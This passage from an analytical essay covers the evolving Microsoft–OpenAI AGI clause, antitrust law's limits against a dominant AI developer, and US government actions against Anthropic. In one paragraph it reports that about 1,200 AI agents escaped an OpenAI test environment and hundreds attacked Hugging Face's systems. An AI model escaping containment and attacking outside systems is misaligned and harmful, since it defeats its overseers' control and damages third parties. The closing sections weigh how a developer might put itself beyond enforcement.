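The 2019 definition leaves a lot to argue about. Fortune (2025) gives a version of OpenAI's public definition that covers most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks. Suppose desk work accounts for a third of all pay. An AI that outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't do any physical work would be AGI under Fortune's version but not under the contract's.

In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report of this by The Information, a technology news site, based on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

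This test protected Microsoft, which would lose its rights only once OpenAI could afford to pay off its early investors. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's report of the trial. A footnote showed the investors' maximum return rising 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI threshold rose at the same rate, it would have doubled in about four years.

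But profit is a poor measure of what an AI can do. If Alder and Birch both built AGI and competed until the price fell to cost, neither could make $100 billion, so neither would count as having AGI under a contract like this. A chatbot that made $10 billion a year in profit could pass the test after ten years without being able to do most jobs. The test was about the *ability* to generate profits, so the two sides could also have argued about forecasts long before there were any profits.

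Reports from this period differ on what Microsoft would have lost. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. OpenAI said on its website that AGI was excluded. A company's own public description is usually better evidence than an anonymous source, but the 2023 agreement was secret, and its terms may have differed from the website's summary.

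### The expert panel

The terms became much clearer on 28 October 2025, when both companies published the same summary of a new agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the claim. The summary also listed what would happen to each of Microsoft's rights (OpenAI, 2025). Most importantly, Microsoft's licence to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

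The panel lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't give the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would judge an AI by what it could do or by how much money it could make.

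On 27 April the companies amended the agreement again. According to OpenAI's announcement, its payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and other commentators took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| | OpenAI's earlier public description | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI, if the panel agrees | Makes no difference to the terms below |
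| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Covers only pre-AGI technology | Runs through 2032 and includes AGI, but is exclusive only until AGI | Runs through 2032 and isn't exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Not listed separately | End with verified AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms cover only pre-AGI technology | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |

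Under the terms in force immediately before the April 2026 deal, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue once AGI was verified, but it would have kept its licence to the models. Some reports of the deal confused the terms in the first two columns. Willison describes a clause that would have made Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the clause secured those rights only until AGI. Both descriptions match an earlier version of OpenAI's website.

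The immediate reason for the April changes was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft thought this might violate its contract. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share, reportedly 20%, of its own sales of OpenAI's models.

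### Who would have wanted AGI declared

The October 2025 terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. Press reports say OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though the companies have never confirmed the figure. At $100 billion in annual revenue, OpenAI would save $20 billion if the panel verified AGI a year sooner. Microsoft then owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would indirectly get back $5.4 billion but still be $14.6 billion worse off. Each company could therefore justify spending a great deal on experts and lawyers to argue over a one-year difference in the verification date.

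Under the earlier arrangement, OpenAI's board could have decided by a vote whether AGI had been reached. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft could presumably have sued if the board had called an ordinary chatbot AGI, but it would have had to argue about what OpenAI's systems could do, and OpenAI had most of the evidence.

The clause became more valuable to OpenAI as AGI seemed nearer. Suppose it would save OpenAI $100 billion if AGI arrived while the agreement was in force. At a 1% chance of that, the clause is worth about $1 billion to OpenAI, and Microsoft can accept it as a minor risk. At a 30% chance, it is worth $30 billion, and Microsoft has a strong reason to remove it. Similarly, a company bound by a windfall clause has more reason to escape it as the windfall becomes more likely.

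OpenAI could also benefit from the clause without using it, because, as *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out, the board's power to declare AGI gave OpenAI leverage in renegotiations. Microsoft had leverage too. Under the 2019 deal, major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. A Microsoft executive testified that these approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI needed that conversion to keep SoftBank's full investment.

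In October 2025 each company therefore had something the other wanted. Microsoft supported the conversion and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In return it got a licence that would continue after AGI, a check on OpenAI's power to declare AGI, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The published terms don't show how much of this Microsoft got because of the clause.

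### Why a date is easier to enforce

A judge can tell when 2032 has ended, but to decide whether an AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the judge would need to choose which jobs to count, how to weight them and how much human help to allow, then get access to the AI and test it. Referring the decision to the panel would have left the same questions for experts to answer.

The cap on payments is nearly as simple. The companies haven't published it, but GeekWire cites a report that it is $38 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, which PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) projects will happen around 2028. The companies could still disagree about what counts as revenue, particularly when OpenAI sells through a partner such as Amazon, but accountants have a lot of practice settling such questions.

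A date or a cap also removes OpenAI's financial incentive to call a model AGI and Microsoft's to deny it. Definitions of AI milestones are easy to adjust. The Decoder gives the example of OpenAI's plan to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would define what that meant when the time came. A company can run a research programme that way, but it could hardly rely on a contract that let the other side define the threshold at the end.

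The October agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI itself, but the resulting models would be subject to limits on compute until OpenAI declared AGI. These limits were a compromise between a date and a test of ability. An auditor can add up the compute used in a training run, though it is only a rough guide to ability.

A drawback of fixed dates is that they don't depend on when AGI arrives. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can sell it for more than four years, which the 2019 clause was supposed to prevent. Under the present terms, Microsoft won't have a licence to AGI if OpenAI builds it in 2033.

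Companies can also exploit an end date. If the value of OpenAI's models doubled every year, the last year of Microsoft's licence would be worth about as much as all the earlier years together. OpenAI might want to hold back a model finished in late 2032 until January 2033. The delay would be expensive if OpenAI had close competitors, but much less so if it had a long lead.

Recursive self-improvement makes it especially important whether a licence covers models that the developer never sells. The October agreement counted models intended only for internal use as research, so Microsoft's rights to them would have ended once AGI was verified or after 2030. If OpenAI kept its best model for AI research in-house, Microsoft could have lost access to that model while keeping its licence to ChatGPT. The April announcement describes a Microsoft licence for "models and products" but doesn't specify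 what happened to the research rights.

### Two companies that needed each other

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a vague clause when AGI seemed remote, tried to make it more precise when the stakes rose, and then replaced it with dates and a cap. They did this without asking a court to decide what AGI was. This suggests that companies can adapt a contract to a very uncertain technology as long as both gain from continuing to work together.

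Microsoft and OpenAI both had a lot to gain. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft still owned about 24% of OpenAI, which relied on it for much of its computing. Neither had an overwhelming lead in AI. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the April deal partly acknowledged that neither company was clearly ahead any more. Microsoft was already working with Anthropic as well.

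A developer far ahead of its rivals, with its own data centres and enough money to do without investors, might have kept the clause, because Microsoft would have had little to offer in exchange for it. The developer could have waited until it built AGI, declared that it had done so, and kept the technology for itself.

Even that wouldn't have shown whether such a developer would break its contracts, because the original clause allowed it to leave. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped returns and cutting ties with them. The investors would have no legal recourse, because they had agreed to this. The present terms would be a harder test of whether a dominant OpenAI would honour its contracts, because it would have to keep licensing its models to Microsoft through 2032, even after AGI.

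## Could courts, regulators and governments stop a dominant developer?

If OpenAI stopped supplying its models to Microsoft before 2032, Microsoft could sue. But a developer could also come to dominate the market without breaking any contracts. Competition (antitrust) law can do little against a company that wins by having the best product. Governments have stronger powers, and in 2026 the United States used two of them against Anthropic.

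### Winning with a better product is legal

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise a market but not simply to have a monopoly. In 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished companies that gain or keep a monopoly wilfully from those that grow because of a better product, good management or luck. In 2004 it added that a lawful monopolist may charge monopoly prices.

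Suppose self-improvement cuts the cost of running Alder's AI to $1 an hour, while Birch's still costs $5. American law would probably allow Alder to charge $4, which drives Birch out of business, and then raise its price to $20.

Predatory price cuts can be illegal, but since 1993 the Supreme Court has required proof that the price was below cost and that the company was likely to earn back its losses later. Suppose an hour costs Alder $1 to provide, and it sells 10 billion hours in a year at 50 cents each, losing $5 billion and driving Birch out of business. If Alder can then charge $3 at the same rate of sales, it recoups the loss in three months. But if customers can switch to an open-weight model that costs $1 to run, Alder can't raise its price enough to earn the money back, and the case against it fails even though Birch is bankrupt.

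A 2007 ruling applied a similar test to companies that outbid their rivals for supplies. In an earlier example, Alder could earn $100,000 from each chip and paid $75,000, which left Birch with none. Because Alder made money at that price, outbidding Birch would normally be legal.

American companies rarely have to supply their rivals, either. The best-known exception is a 1985 case against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen. It stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court has since said the case is at or near the outer limit of what the law covers. The company lost because it gave up profitable sales to hurt a rival, so a developer that has never sold its best model is legally safer than one that sells it and then stops. This could make developers more reluctant to start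 selling.

The law is stricter about mergers and exclusive deals. The authorities could try to stop Alder from buying Birch or a chip maker, or from paying data centres to turn Birch away. Competition law is therefore less useful against a developer that doesn't need such tactics because its own AI keeps making its product better and cheaper.

### How European law differs

European Union law also lets a company become dominant, but a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to damage the competition that remains.

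| What a dominant Alder does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Charges a very high price after its rivals close | Legal | Illegal if the price is excessive, but such cases are rare |
| Charges $1.50 an hour when running the AI costs $1 and training it cost another $1 | Probably legal | Illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor |
| Charges less than the $1 running cost | Illegal if Alder is likely to recoup the loss | Presumed illegal, without proof that Alder could recoup the loss |
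| Refuses to sell its best model to rivals | Almost always legal | Illegal in exceptional cases, mainly when rivals can't compete without it |

The $1.50 price is the most realistic of these, because developers spend so much on training. European law might protect Birch in such a price war, though customers would pay more for AI in the meantime.

The European rule on refusing to sell has also become broader. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that the rule can apply to a product that isn't indispensable if its owner designed it for other companies to use. A model that Alder rents to app makers might count, but one it built only for its own researchers probably wouldn't.

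The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales in the previous business year. If Alder's sales grew tenfold in a year, the largest possible fine would be only 1% of its current sales.

### Five years is a long time in AI

The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In August 2024, the judge found that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025, almost five years after the case began, the judge chose the remedies. The EU's case about Google's shopping service took nearly 14 years from the start of the investigation to the final appeal.

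If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 25,000-fold during a case as long as the American one. A developer with a six-month lead would have either used that lead or lost it long before the judgment.

Delay can also make a remedy less necessary. ChatGPT came out two years into the Google case, and competition from AI was one reason the judge chose milder remedies than the government wanted.

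Within weeks, a court can order a company to stop a practice while a case continues. But the plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win, which is hard against a company whose monopoly came from better technology. The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of the delay by imposing duties in advance on platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers".

### Regulate early or wait?

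The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to act before any AI company dominates. They think AI may be a natural monopoly, for two of the reasons Korinek and Vipra gave: the high fixed cost of training and the feedback from users' data. Their proposals include regulating developers' prices and products, funding competitors, building a public alternative and sharing developers' profits with users. They argue that if governments wait, customers will suffer in the meantime and an established monopolist will fight harder against regulation.

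The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree. Their 2026 Minnesota Law Review essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argues that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite estimates that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

Followers can also train similar models for much less. The cost of training a model of a given ability has been halving about every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million to match after two years. In Goldstein and Salib's comparison, the first railway wouldn't have kept its monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

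They also think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve their models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, and they most need engineers who can design good problems.

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would recommend doing nothing, "at least for now". They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from their inventions. A few months of high profits could reward the leader before followers undercut it. They think price regulation would be especially harmful because officials would have to decide which improvements to pay for when even leading researchers disagree about what will work.

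This is a good case against regulating an industry in which followers catch up within months. It is weaker if there is a strong self-improvement loop, which the essay doesn't consider, because the leader could move further ahead while followers copied its last model. Goldstein and Salib also set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated.

The two sides also disagree about how well late regulation would work. Suppose early rules would cost society $200 billion in lost innovation but prevent a monopoly that would cost it $2 trillion.

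- If late rules would prevent only half of the $2 trillion loss, acting early saves an extra $1 trillion if a monopoly emerges. It is worth doing if the chance of a monopoly is above 20%.
- If late rules would prevent 95% of the loss, acting early saves at most an extra $100 billion, which is less than it costs. Waiting is better even if a monopoly is certain.

A strong self-improvement loop would make a monopoly more likely and rules adopted late less effective, so people who expect such a loop have two reasons to act early.

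### When developers agree to slow down

The Sherman Act also bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and this ban could hinder an attempt to slow the AI race. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives his two main reasons. One was that recursive self-improvement was shortening the time between generations of models. The other was an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

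Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the July incident.

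The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and American courts don't treat similar behaviour by competitors as enough to prove an agreement.

If the companies did agree, safety might not be a good defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The plaintiffs in the AI case similarly say that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

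Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight is more cautious, because existing exemptions give only partial protection and a court could treat a slowdown as an agreement to restrict output.

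Others suspect the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. The Trump administration later called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts asked in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

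A slowdown by itself would probably help smaller developers, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. Ferguson's concern is more convincing if the leaders also get rules adopted that newcomers can't afford to follow, or use their safety talks to discuss prices and release dates.

Outside evaluators might make some of those talks between companies unnecessary. Amodei's plan begins by giving independent organisations such as METR ongoing access to developers' systems, much like an employee's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can stop a dangerous race in time if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. Evaluators could give both firms that information.

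### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

Governments can act much faster than competition authorities. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

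SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all its customers, including Americans. The government took one of the world's best AI models off the market within about a day, without going to court.

It wasn't clear that the order was legal. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law, which normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, not the use of an AI model. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

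Anthropic obeyed the order even though the government's legal authority was doubtful. But the order targeted foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept using the models for research. An order like this could cut a developer's income without stopping its self-improvement loop.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's other dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

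According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. Judge Rita Lin noted that using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

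On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures that month while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that the law didn't allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

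In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system would fail to respond when needed, because Anthropic could build its restrictions into Claude through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly limits its product.

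Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the restrictions on defence contracts therefore remain in force. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

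The government could exclude Anthropic because it had alternatives. Hegseth told the company that his department had many other vendors. Even so, the department gave itself about six months to remove Claude. The day after the formal designation, one of its senior officials was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing "we are very close here". If Anthropic had been the only supplier of AI this good, excluding it might have hurt the military more than the company. The government would then have had more reason to force Anthropic to supply it.

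The case also gives developers a reason to want strong courts. Anthropic needed a judge to protect it from the president, and a company that had destroyed the courts' authority would not have that protection.

### What would put a developer beyond the law

A court relies on other people to enforce its judgments. If Alder refused to pay a fine, the government could have banks freeze its accounts. If that didn't work, it could cut off the electricity to Alder's data centres or arrest its directors. These measures work only if the state is stronger than Alder and willing to use its strength.

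| What Alder depends on | How a government could use it | What Alder would need to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Block new deliveries | Its own chip factories, or enough chips to outlast the dispute |
| Energy | Disconnect its data centres | Its own power stations and fuel |
| Territory | Seize its buildings and equipment | A country whose government will protect it |
| Physical security | Send police or soldiers | Enough force to resist them |

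These controls work at very different speeds. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a pause in AI development without controlling the supply of chips. But blocking new chips would do little to stop a developer that needed only six more months, because its existing chips would keep running. Disconnecting the power would stop them at once, unless the developer generated its own.

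Moving abroad would leave Alder dependent on a different government, which could also seize its data centres. A small country might be easier to influence or overpower than the United States, but it would be less able to protect Alder from other countries.

Even a company with territory and an army can remain subject to a state. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company ruled much of India with roughly 200,000 soldiers, yet Parliament took away most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and its rule over India in 1858. The company's directors and shareholders were in Britain, and its powers came from a British charter. An AI developer with robots instead of soldiers might depend less on people whom a government could threaten or persuade.

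Alder wouldn't need an army to defy a court if the government was unwilling to enforce the ruling. Suppose Alder's AI saves the government $50 billion a year and would take two years to replace. Shutting Alder down would then cost the government $100 billion, so the government might not do it to enforce a $10 billion judgment.

The government could avoid much of that cost by taking over the AI instead of shutting it down. According to Lin's ruling, once Anthropic has delivered the military's version of Claude to the government's systems, it can't access, alter or switch off that copy. A government with its own copies of Alder's AI could keep using them throughout a dispute with Alder.

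But those copies wouldn't improve. If Alder had a strong self-improvement loop, a six-month-old copy might be a poor substitute for the newest model, or a poor defence against it. The government would also have to take over Alder's research and find people who could run it.
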